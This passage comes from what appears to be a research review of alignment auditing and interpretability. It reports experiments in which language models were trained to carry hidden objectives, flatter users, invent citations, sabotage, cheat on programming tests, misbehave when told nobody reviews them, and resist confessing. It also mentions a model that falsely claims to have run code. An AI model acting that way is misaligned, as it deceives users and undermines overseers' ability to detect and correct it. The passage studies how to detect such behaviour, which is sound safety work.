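Researchers have only indirect measures of coverage for language models, and even these show gaps. When Leask and colleagues enlarged their GPT-2 dictionary from 768 entries to 98,304, the average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling reduced the error by 18 per cent but the last by only 6 per cent, so enlarging the dictionary further would remove the remaining error slowly.

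They also replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well GPT-2 still predicted text. The largest dictionary recovered 98 per cent of the performance that the model loses when all the layer's activations are set to zero. The missing 2 per cent can still be a noticeable loss, because setting a whole layer to zero does enormous damage. The figure is also an average over ordinary text, so it can stay high even when a rarely used mechanism is lost.

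### Audits with planted behaviours

Researchers can also create a known answer by training a real language model to have a hidden behaviour and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Such experiments are hard to repeat because participants know the answer after taking part once.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, tested an AI agent on a model with a hidden goal. The agent could chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools. It found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses, but combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

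Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of tools in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russian interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

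An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent could always question the model in an ordinary chat, so the results show how much each additional tool helped.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
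| Unusual prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's messages, prepared by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings for the model's own answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

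The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. They use a helper model to write many varied prompts of unusual kinds. The same kinds of prompt didn't help when the agent had to write them itself, and it often didn't use them at all. For example, in two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did.

Tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help with some behaviours. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two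 helper-written prompting tools.

Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. A better agent might have learned more from the same features, so the low scores don't measure how much information the features contained.

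Anthropic has also tested the audit it uses before releasing models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. Three successes are weak evidence that the audit reliably catches even this kind of saboteur, since an audit with a 37 per cent detection rate would catch all three about 5 per cent of the time.

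Subtler behaviour is harder to catch. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* describes a test in which an agent examined ten models instructed to misbehave in particular ways. The agent found some of the behaviours inconsistently, including self-promotion and deliberately poor research work.

### Finding a behaviour by teaching it

Questioning a model reveals a hidden behaviour only if the auditor thinks of a question that triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training the model on examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of its trainable weights to change. The idea is that a model that already has the hidden behaviour will pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it from scratch.

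Kane and colleagues first trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. In that case, one of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack couldn't distinguish these models from harmless versions. But when the researchers changed about 3 to 10 per cent of the weights, most of the five learned their own hidden behaviour clearly faster than the harmless versions did. The share matters because every model learns nothing if too few weights are changed and everything if too many are.

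The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, changing only 5 per cent of the trainable weights. It learned to make false claims about running code 64 per cent as strongly as when all the trainable weights could change, compared with 0 per cent for each of the other two behaviours.

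The auditor still has to suspect a behaviour and write examples of it. The examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly, since related ones were enough to separate seven AuditBench models from the original model. But the list of suspected behaviours is a test class, and the method misses any behaviour unrelated to those on the list. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

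### Why planted cases don't bound the rest

The share of planted behaviours an audit finds is a reasonable basis for estimating how many problems it missed in a new model only if the problems that arise in ordinary training are as easy to find as the planted ones. Under that assumption, if an audit finds 58 per cent of planted behaviours and then finds seven problems in a new model, the model had about 12 problems and five remain. The rule of three depends on a similar assumption about test prompts.

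Nobody has a representative sample of unplanted behaviours, so this condition can't be checked. Even within AuditBench, with the same 14 behaviours and the same tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. The combinations differed only in how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the behaviours in and how they had trained the models not to confess.

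Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours may be easier to find because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A behaviour that emerges during general training may be spread more widely. A tool that recognised only the traces of narrow training could therefore find every planted behaviour and none of the others.

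Testing on naturally occurring behaviours only partly solves the problem. Kane and colleagues could test their method on false claims about running code only because an earlier search had found those claims. Researchers can use a natural behaviour as a test case only if some method has already found it, so these tests leave out the behaviours that are hardest to find.

Failures to find planted behaviours are more informative than successes, because a miss proves that a tool is incomplete. The audits have shown this for every tool tested on AuditBench. Planted behaviours are also a fair way to compare tools, as long as nobody treats the best tool's score as the share of all problems it would find.

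### Complete accounts or useful findings

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these results, and some still aim at complete reverse engineering. Paulo and Belrose trace this goal to earlier researchers who hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might allow developers to verify that a model will never lie. Developers couldn't verify this with a partial list of features. For the same reason, ARC would rather explain the small AlgZoo networks fully than a large model in part.

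The disagreement between dictionaries doesn't refute this ambition. The artificial tests were built to have a correct dictionary, and most autoencoders still missed it. The same failure in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no correct list of features. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that part of the disagreement would disappear with a better choice of unit, but researchers still have to find that unit and show that it is right. Méloux and colleagues point out that anyone who expects competing explanations to disappear in larger models has to demonstrate why.

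Other researchers would settle for partial findings that are useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a practical way to divide up activations. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever works best for the task. They don't rule out that canonical units exist, but think finding them will take other methods. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict or control a network, it may not matter that another would work equally well.

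An advantage of that standard is that people can already test it, as AuditBench does. But it also means that interpretability tools must be compared with any other method that serves the same purpose, and so far cleverly chosen prompts have done better on average. The case for partial interpretability is therefore strongest where prompting fails, as it might with a model that recognises an audit and behaves well throughout. The AuditBench models trained more strongly not to confess are a mild version of this case, and on those the tools that use activations did worse than chat alone.
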